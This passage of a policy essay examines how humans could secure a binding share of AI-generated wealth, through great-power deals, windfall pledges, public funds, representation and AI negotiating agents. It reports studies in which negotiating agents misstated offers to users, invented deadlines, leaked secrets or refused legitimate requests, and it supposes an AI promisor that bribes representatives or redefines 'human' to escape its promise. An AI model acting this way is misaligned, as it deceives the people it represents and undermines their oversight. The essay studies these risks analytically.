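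If the United States has a chance p of winning, its gamble is worth 10^(4p) units and China's is worth 10^(4(1 − p)). The table shows how the room for a deal changes as p rises.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
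| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The United States prefers an even split to the gamble as long as 4p is below log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, which means a chance of winning below about 92%. By the same reasoning, China stops accepting an even split when the American chance falls below about 8%. Outside that range, the two could still agree, but only on an uneven split. With a 99% chance of winning, the United States would insist on at least 91% of everything, and if it were certain to win, it would have no reason to agree to any split.

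Delay therefore hurts even governments that don't know who is ahead. Suppose the odds are even today, and next year they will be 90 to 10 in favour of one side or the other. Whichever side that is, the amount left over to divide will have fallen from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that, on average, waiting shrinks this amount whatever the odds are now, provided that both sides reason well from the same information. The stronger side has a motive to hold out, since its position in the race may improve. But the weaker side could offer it a larger share for signing now, and both would still be better off than if they waited.

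The two sides' gains depend heavily on the assumption that they value resources logarithmically. If the value of r units were its square root instead, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and an even split would appeal to both sides only if each had between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. If every unit were worth as much as the last, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half of everything, and neither side would agree to an even split. Most politicians probably don't want ten thousand galaxies ten times as much as they want a thousand, but a government that hoped to spread its own civilisation as widely as possible might.

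The two sides also have to roughly agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no split could satisfy both. Moderate overconfidence would still allow a deal, because two governments that each believed they had a 90% chance would together demand just under 8,000. Forethought's example also assumes that both expect a race to end in one side's dominance. A government that thinks AI will be an ordinary industry has no reason to share galaxies with its rival.

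The example leaves out everyone else, but the same arithmetic applies to them. At even odds, the two powers could set aside 1,000 units for the rest of the world and keep 4,500 each, still 45 times what the gamble is worth to either. If one power has a 99% chance of winning, only 879 units remain after each power gets what the gamble is worth to it, too few for a reserve of 1,000. Other countries would therefore find it easiest to ask for a share while the race was close, although nothing would oblige the two powers to agree. Even a deal that both powers liked would need an enforcer.

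### What the two governments have said about AI

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but not about dividing what it produces. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a new dialogue on the "risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

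Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

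A day later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

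The economic part of the relationship concerned ordinary trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump's request that China buy more from American farmers. None of these accounts mentions dividing the income, energy or territory that AI might bring. The closest is the word "benefits" in the remit of the September dialogue, which diplomats could use to raise the subject.

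Xi's aim of keeping AI under human control would help protect people from an AI with its own goals. It would do much less to protect them from the owners of an obedient AI, which is already under human control. People who fear those owners need to know which humans will control the AI and what those humans owe everyone else.

### The Windfall Clause

Companies could make promises to the public without waiting for a treaty. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding pledge to give away part of any extremely large profits, and sign it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. They suggested that profits above roughly 1% of world output, now about $1.2 trillion a year, count as a windfall.

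If a company earned $6 trillion in a year and owed half of everything above the threshold, it would pay $2.4 trillion, or about $290 for every person alive.

As in the deal between great powers, the expected cost of signing is low only while nobody knows who will win. Company directors have to act in the company's interests, and they would struggle to justify giving away trillions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law nonetheless permits the pledge, because its expected cost is low and it could improve relations with staff, customers and governments. If the company has one chance in a thousand of earning that $6 trillion, the expected cost is $2.4 billion. If it has an even chance, the expected cost is $1.2 trillion, and shareholders might well sue directors who signed.

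The company would make its contract with a "distributor", a body set up to receive the money and spend it. The distributor could sue the company if it didn't pay, but members of the public might not be able to. The parties to a contract can also usually agree to change it, and a distributor whose trustees owed their jobs to the company might agree to accept very little.

A company could also keep its profits low without breaking the contract, by spending its income on research or by developing its next AI in a new company that hadn't signed. Investors would probably prefer to fund the new company. The pledge therefore works best if all the leading companies sign, which is also when each loses least by signing.

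The pledge's great attraction is that a company can promise money to people anywhere, whereas taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. They offered the pledge as one tool among many and also supported government action.

### Contracts over income that does not yet exist

Private promises about AI wealth face a legal difficulty because most of that wealth doesn't exist yet. Forethought imagines that the US government might give every citizen a tradeable certificate for a share of some stars. Suppose a woman has $50,000 in savings and expects her certificate to be worth $50 million. She wants to promise part of it to someone now, perhaps in exchange for help if she turns out to be poor. She can put her savings in escrow, where a third party holds them until the terms are met, but that secures only a thousandth of what she expects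 to own.

A contract over the certificate itself would be hard to enforce. In most countries with English-style common law, people generally can't transfer a right to income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Even after the government had confirmed that the certificates were coming, courts might not let a recipient sign hers away, because the law is meant to protect people from rashly selling their future income. A private arbitrator could rule that she owed the money but couldn't seize it.

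These difficulties depend on how governments hand out the new resources. If they auctioned the stars, people could make deals in ordinary money, since someone with twice as much money could buy twice as many stars. The United States has auctioned rights to radio frequencies, an idea people treated as a joke when it was first seriously proposed. The first auction raised more than $600 million. If governments made the resources impossible to sell, people could trade only their influence over how to use them.

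Courts enforce a company's promise to pay a share of future profits, but only against that company, so the claim is worthless if another company earns the profits. Shares are a safer form of the same promise. A fund that owns 1% of a company already has a claim to 1% of whatever the company later earns, unless the company dilutes that claim by issuing new shares. Anyone who sincerely promises to share future wealth could therefore prove it by handing over shares now.

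### Public funds and dividends

Some governments already own shares on behalf of their citizens. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian, but no individual can demand a portion of it. The government spends part of the fund each year under a guideline that parliament adopted and could change.

Alaska also has an oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them the next year, holding that residents have no right to the dividend unless the legislature approves the money and the governor doesn't veto it.

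A government gives stronger protection when it transfers property to named people. Under a law that Congress passed in 2025, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Congress could cancel the deposits for later children, but taking accounts that children already own would be harder. Britain had a similar scheme until a new government closed it to children born after 2010, though children who already had accounts kept them.

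However, the amounts are tiny. At about 3.6 million births a year, the American deposits total $3.6 billion annually, well under 0.01 per cent of the value of the US stock market. A scheme on this model would have to be thousands of times larger to give people a substantial share of an economy run by AI.

### What companies have promised

A company can replace a promise about windfall profits before any windfall arrives, as OpenAI did. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

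Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns limited to 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule and $130 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old rule and only $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought. The trade leaves the nonprofit better off in most ordinary futures but much worse off if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the case the limit was meant for.

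The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring and allowed it after obtaining concessions. They can also act if the OpenAI Foundation misuses its assets. An ordinary person who thinks humanity is getting too little from OpenAI has no comparable power.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This could be an enormous sum, and they may well give it. But such a pledge usually isn't binding until the money has gone to a charity, and the founders choose who benefits.

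| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can end or reduce it | Whether it covers foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Windfall Clause | The distributor, in court | The company and the distributor together | Yes, if the distributor chooses |
| Norway's oil fund | Voters, through parliament | Parliament | No |
| Alaska's dividend | Residents, once the state has approved the money | The legislature or the governor | Only immigrants with lasting legal status |
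| US children's accounts | The account holder | Congress, most easily for children not yet born | No |
| The OpenAI Foundation's stake | Two state attorneys general | The Foundation's board, within legal limits | It may help them, but they have no right to anything |
| Founders' pledges | Usually nobody | The founder | If the founder chooses |

The promises that are easiest to enforce cover the fewest people. A citizen of Kenya or Bangladesh could benefit from a company's generosity but could not vote in US congressional elections or sue over Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend.

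Foreigners can protect themselves a little by buying shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including many that build or supply AI, so Norwegians will receive some of the profits even if their country never produces a leading AI company. Poorer countries have much less to invest. Shares also protect foreigners only as long as the countries where the companies are based respect their ownership. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a good reason, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage might freeze foreign assets for a much weaker one.

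## Who would negotiate for humans, and who would be covered

Some human has to accept a guarantee on behalf of the others. The promisor, whether it's an AI or a group of people with obedient AI, can often choose whom it deals with, and it has a reason to choose whoever asks for the least.

The United States obtained Cherokee land through a treaty that the Cherokee government didn't sign. On 29 December 1835, about 500 Cherokees met American officials at New Echota, Georgia, and claimed to represent their nation of 16,000, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *The Treaty of New Echota and the Trail of Tears* (2016). Twenty Cherokees signed the treaty, which gave up 7 million acres in exchange for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The principal chief, John Ross, and the other officers of the Cherokee government weren't there.

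Smithsonian magazine's *The Treaty That Forced the Cherokee People from Their Homelands* recounts that the Cherokee National Council voted to reject the treaty. Thousands of Cherokees petitioned Congress to void it, and one petition, reproduced on the teaching site DocsTeach, had 3,352 signatures. The Senate approved the treaty anyway, by one vote. In 1838, soldiers rounded up the Cherokees who had stayed, and about 4,000 people died on the journey west.

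The Cherokees who signed the treaty believed that removal was inevitable and wanted to negotiate terms while they still could. Someone might justify a hasty deal with a superintelligence in the same way. Cherokee law punished unauthorised land sales with death, and in 1839 other Cherokees killed three of the treaty's leading supporters. Neither the law nor the killings brought the land back, because the United States, as the stronger side, had decided whose signatures were valid.

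### Four separate jobs

Somebody has to authorise a deal, negotiate it, hold the share, and demand a remedy if the promisor breaks the agreement. A trade union divides these jobs sensibly. The members vote on an offer, a few officials negotiate it, and each worker receives her own wages. If the employer doesn't pay, either the union or the worker can sue.

The negotiating group has to be small enough to keep secrets and answer quickly, but a deal that binds billions of people needs much wider approval. A negotiator who will also hold the humans' share may accept worse terms if they let him handle more of the money. And if only one body can demand a remedy, the promisor can save money by bribing that body not to demand it.

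South Korea's government did all four jobs in 1965. Japan gave it $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans, and the two governments declared that this settled all claims from Japan's colonial rule, including those of Koreans forced to work in Japanese mines and factories. South Korea spent most of the money on industry and infrastructure. This helped make the country rich, but the victims received very little. In 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the victims could still sue Japanese companies. Japan's government disputes this ruling.

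A guarantee could avoid this by letting any individual demand a remedy, even if a government has already settled. The promisor would probably offer a little less if so many people could enforce the deal, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile.

### Why humanity can't bargain as one party

Suppose an AI will gain 10,000 units of resources if the 1,000 people who run its data centres let it expand, and nothing if they refuse. If humanity bargained as one party and split the gain equally with the AI, it would get 5,000 units. But each of the 1,000 might settle for one unit, enough to make them richer than anyone alive today. The AI would then give up 1,000 units, and the other 8.2 billion people would get nothing. If the AI needed only half of the 1,000, they would undercut one another and accept even less.

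Any of them might sign without meaning to betray anyone, because he thinks that somebody else will sign if he doesn't or that his own group will use the resources well. People's ability to act separately also makes it easier for humans to offer payments to AIs, since a few rich people can do so without asking everyone else.

Even if everybody agreed to act together, they might not agree on what to ask for. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank the three kinds of share as follows:

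| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | A percentage | A territory | A fixed quantity |
| Group B | A territory | A fixed quantity | A percentage |
| Group C | A fixed quantity | A percentage | A territory |

If three groups of humans voted on which guarantee to accept, two might prefer a percentage of resources to a territory, two a territory to a fixed quantity, and two a fixed quantity to a percentage. Whichever option they chose, two groups would prefer another. A promisor that could set the order of the votes would ask them to choose first between a territory and a percentage, and then between the winner and a fixed quantity. The percentage would win the first vote and lose the second to the fixed quantity. As the economy grew, the promisor would then have to give up far less than if it had promised a percentage. Humans would therefore need to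 settle the voting rules before the promisor made its offers.

### Who gets a share

In Forethought's example of an early deal, the United States and China divide 10,000 units of future resources equally. About 350 million people live in the United States and 1.42 billion in China. If the deal creates no duty to anyone else, it leaves about 6.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people without any claim.

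Forethought argues that such a deal could still be better for the world than victory for one side, because a single autocrat could impose his values on everybody. Under a deal, people could compare the two systems, and the two could trade with each other. That's a fair point, but someone in Nigeria would benefit from the choice only if one of the systems let her in.

The table shows what other ways of dividing the same 10,000 units would give.

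| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each of the two powers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| An equal share for each of the 193 UN members | 52 | 52 | 9,896 |
| An equal share for each person | 427 | 1,732 | 7,841 |
| In proportion to present private wealth | About 3,500 | About 2,000 | About 4,500 |

Giving every state an equal share would strongly favor people in small states. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as much as India, so each Tuvaluan would get nearly 150,000 times as much as each Indian. Dividing resources in proportion to present wealth would disturb existing owners least, so it would be the easiest rule to get powerful people to accept. But the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of all wealth, so about 4 billion people would share 200 units.

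An equal share for each person has the best claim to be fair, and powerful states might have reason to accept it. In Forethought's example, each of the two powers should accept any guaranteed share above 100 units if the odds of winning a race are even. Equal shares per person would give both more than that, so both would prefer them to racing. The United States would still prefer them as long as it thought its chance of winning was below about 66%. Both would refuse equal shares for states, which would give each 52 units, because that is worth less to them than the chance of winning the race.

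However, the two powers would do even better by excluding everyone else. Other countries would need some way to penalize them for this, for instance by withholding chips or the machines that make them.

### Five ways to represent people

| Form | Authority | Competence | Loyalty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Other governments already accept it | High in rich states | Often to rulers first | Citizens of the states that sign |
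| A global assembly or vote | Strong if governments accept the result | Low without good advisers | Good, though a promisor could bribe or persuade members | Potentially everyone alive |
| Trustees | Comes from a founding document | Can be high | Depends on who can remove them | Anyone the document names, including future people |
| AI delegates | Comes from each person represented | Potentially the highest | Hard to check | People with access to a good one |
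| Individual claims that nobody can sell | Each holder acts for himself | Low | Complete | Everyone on the register |

States are the only bodies on this list that can sign a treaty now. But a government can sign away its citizens' claims, and some governments weren't chosen by their citizens.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended legalising it. The government then held a referendum, in which 66% of voters agreed. The same division of work would suit a guarantee, with an assembly considering it carefully and the whole electorate authorising it.

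Other assemblies have had less influence. In 2004, 160 citizens of British Columbia designed a new voting system for the province. In a referendum, 57.7% of voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of them and weakened many others.

The only assembly for the whole world so far met online in 2021. Its 100 members, chosen by lottery, discussed climate change and presented a non-binding declaration at the UN climate summit. In an assembly of that size, each member represents 82 million people, and a country of 10 million has only about an 11% chance of getting a seat. A larger assembly could fix this but would be slower and more expensive.

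People who lose a vote also have to accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a system in which an AI interviewed people about their experiences of a policy issue and then displayed those experiences next to predicted support for the policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their wishes, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate. Such a display might help a fair settlement last, but a promisor could also use it to make people content with a bad one.

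Trustees can look after people who can't act for themselves, but only if someone else can hold the trustees to account. From 1887, the US government held land and income in trust for individual Native Americans, and it kept such poor records that it couldn't say how much it owed them. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation, sued in 1996. The government settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, far less than the plaintiffs thought it owed. The government had also been the stronger party in the original bargain, and a guarantee should avoid making the stronger party the trustee.

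If each person owned a claim, nobody would have to trust a representative to pass the money on. But billions of separate owners can't negotiate with a superintelligence, so individual claims are a better way to hold the share and demand a remedy than to make the deal. States could sign a guarantee after a global vote, and individuals would then own the claims. The negotiators would still need help from AI.

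### What happens when AI acts for people

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contrasts a single AI politician, meant to listen to everyone, with many personal agents, each controlled by a different person. Personal agents could in principle take part in discussions that nobody has time to attend, and understand proposals that few people could follow.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that such an agent represents a person well if it leads the group to an outcome that is, on average, worth the same to everyone as if the person had taken part, even if the agent uses different words. This is a good standard for a village meeting. In talks with a superintelligence, though, people would want their agent to do better than they would have done themselves, and then they'd have no clear way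 to tell whether it had.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how easily people can miss the difference between a stronger and a weaker AI negotiator. Claude models bought and sold possessions for 69 of the company's employees, who couldn't intervene once bargaining began. The employees carried out the deals from only one version of the experiment, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was.

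On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more than the weaker one as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one version and the weaker in another, 11 preferred what the weaker one had got them. These were cheap goods whose value the owners knew, and people would find it much harder to notice a bad deal if their agent were negotiating over galaxies.

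Staying involved while an AI agent negotiates for you helps, but not reliably. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations for *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, with another AI playing the human user. Agents got 13.7% more on average when the user took part. An opening conversation alone produced about half of that gain, and there was no gain when the user only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you".

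When a user was present, however, agents misbehaved towards that user in 14.3% of games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Humans overseeing talks about a guarantee would need to see the actual offers instead of relying on their agent's account.

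Agents also have trouble keeping secrets without refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models private instructions, such as the lowest price a car seller would accept, and had another party press them for the information. Nine models did fairly well, leaking secrets in 12% of trials and refusing legitimate requests in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but refused legitimate requests in 67%. Training and better instructions reduced one problem only by making the other worse. Li works for a company that sells such agents, which is a reason to treat the findings about remedies with some caution, but hardly a reason to doubt the failures.

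If an agent revealed the smallest share that humans would accept, the promisor would have no reason to offer more. Humans could instead give their agent no authority to accept less than a set minimum. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents under fixed mandates of this kind, so that testers can tell exactly when an agent exceeds its authority.

When many agents negotiate, some of the people they represent may get more than others for bad reasons. In Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, agents representing simulated people divided a budget for AI safety in 5,947 discussions. The results moved towards the wishes of people whose agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Equal speaking limits and a common model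 would remove some of this inequality, but a common model would also give every agent the same flaws.

Anthis and colleagues also tried the system with 746 real people. Participants rated speaking for themselves in a discussion with AI agents 7.6 out of 10, having an agent speak for them 6.9, and having a single AI interview them and decide alone 6.1. Similarly, many of the 289 American adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) were happy for AI to do much of a task if a human kept oversight or the final say.

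People may not use that final say. Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for their users, who can correct anything the agents write. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *Habermolt* that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever corrected an opinion. The agents' opinions were also suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Interviewing people about the specific topic made the opinions more varied, but longer personal profiles didn't.

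The agents also tended to agree on vague statements. The statements they jointly preferred averaged 1.9 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could use them. Statements from a single AI told to be specific scored 3.4 but represented the agents less well. A guarantee needs exact quantities and borders, so agreement on a general principle wouldn't be enough.

Helping to build the agent doesn't solve this. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people help design agents to state their preferences about household energy. Most came to trust their agents, but an independent check found that the agents' answers only partly matched theirs. The sample is too small to measure how common this problem is, but the result is a reason for caution.

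It also matters who supplies the agent. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, say that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of its user, its developer and society. If people are bargaining with the AI company that built their agent, the agent's developer is also the opposing party. If they're bargaining with an AI that has its own goals, their agent might share those goals. Humans would want to have agents from several independent developers before the promisor was strong enough to tamper with them.

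### Agreeing to terms one can't fully understand

Humans should rely on terms that they can check themselves. A patient can consent to an operation she couldn't perform because she knows its purpose and risks, her surgeon has a legal duty to her, and she can ask another surgeon. A promisor that wants the resources for itself has no such duty to humans. Most people can understand a term that lets humans keep the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it, but they can't check a 400-page formula for dividing the output of machines that don't exist yet.

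Many courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A guarantee could similarly require unclear terms to be read against the promisor. Before the vote, organisers could also explain the terms to 1,000 people chosen at random and ask them what humans would keep in various situations. If most answered incorrectly, the negotiators would have to revise the terms. This test might rule out some complicated deals that would benefit humans, but it would make it harder for a promisor to hide terms that would harm them.

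For private deals, Forethought suggests a stricter requirement that people pass a test before they can trade future resources. A hard test would exclude many who wanted to trade, and if the test measured wisdom, people would keep arguing about what wisdom is. It makes more sense to test whether the promisor's terms are understandable than to take rights away from people who don't understand them.

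Good terms at the start may not be enough. In October 1992, the Russian government began to offer vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles, exchangeable for shares in state companies. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, and few people knew how shares worked. Many Russians sold their vouchers cheaply, and some entrusted them to investment funds, a number of which collapsed. Well-connected insiders ended up with much of the country's industry.

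Selling was sometimes reasonable. Suppose a woman who can't afford food has a claim that will be worth $50,000 in ten years, and someone offers her $500 for it today. If the law lets her sell only 10%, she gets $50 and keeps a share that will be worth $45,000. The cap prevents most of the loss, but she still can't afford food. A guarantee should therefore pay something from the first year, so that people don't have to sell.

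Forethought's 10% cap would also have to apply for life. Someone who sold a tenth of her remaining claim every year would have only 12% left after 20 years. Even with a lifetime cap, a buyer who bought a tenth of everyone's claim would hold the equivalent of 820 million people's full claims, so the law would also have to limit how much anyone could buy. Banning sales altogether would be simpler, though the ban would also have to cover votes on how to use the resources. Most democracies already ban the sale of votes.

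Cooling-off periods are easy to add and modestly useful. Shoppers in the European Union generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, which helps those who bought in a hurry. But people won't learn to judge a deal about the distant future in two weeks, and a persuasive AI could keep trying to influence them throughout. A long pause could also be dangerous for humanity as a whole, because its bargaining position may be getting worse every month. The agreement could instead bind the promisor from the day it signs and give humans a year to withdraw.

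Reviewing a deal later would allow more time to discover a mistake. Forethought notes that courts already cancel contracts because of duress, certain mistakes or grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. It suggests wider grounds for cancelling early deals over future resources. A reviewer would have to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. Buying fire insurance, for example, isn't a bad decision just because the house never burns down.

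The reviewer must also be independent of the stronger side. The US Senate reviewed the Treaty of New Echota, but the United States wanted the Cherokees' land. The Creeks, another Native American nation, did slightly better. After a few of their chiefs signed away land without authority in 1825, the United States cancelled the treaty, but its 1826 replacement still took nearly all the same land in Georgia.

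Cancelling a deal helps only if each side can return what it received. If humans have given up their power to stop an AI, a ruling that they were cheated won't restore that power. They would do better to make concessions in stages, with a review before each one and the most important concession last. A promisor in a hurry might refuse, and humans would then have to decide whether the hurry was a reason for suspicion.

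### People who can't sign yet

A guarantee meant to last millions of years would mostly cover people who haven't been born yet. If only people alive at the signing receive claims, their descendants will depend on inheritance. An only child could inherit two claims from her parents, while each of eight siblings would inherit a quarter of one.

If each person instead receives a new claim at birth, a growing population would dilute the claims of people already alive. If the total were fixed and the population grew 1% a year, each person's share would fall by 63% in a century. Fast-growing groups would also gain at the expense of slow-growing ones. A percentage of a growing economy could make up for the dilution, but a territory or a fixed quantity might not.

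Trustees could hold part of the share for future people, under a rule that lets people now alive spend the income but not the capital. But the unborn can't defend these trustees. For example, Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 that could ask for time to comment on new laws, then let it lapse after one five-year term. The enforcer might therefore have to protect the trustees from living humans as well as from the promisor.

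Digital minds make the problem harder because they could multiply much faster than people. Forethought treats it as an open question whether a person would survive being uploaded to a computer. A guarantee would have to settle this, because it must define who counts as human. If every copy received a full claim, someone who made 8.2 billion copies of himself could take half of the human share. If copies received no claim, people who uploaded themselves would lose theirs, even if they were as conscious as before.

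Copies of a person could divide that person's claim among themselves. This would protect everyone else's share, but if someone made a thousand copies, each would have very little without having chosen it. The rules could require people to provide for a copy before making it.

A promisor could exploit a loose definition too. An AI that preferred other minds to existing people, as Nate Soares fears, could give the human share to minds it designed, call them human, and claim to have kept its promise. Requiring existing holders to approve any new kind of beneficiary would prevent this, but it would also let them exclude digital minds that deserved a share.
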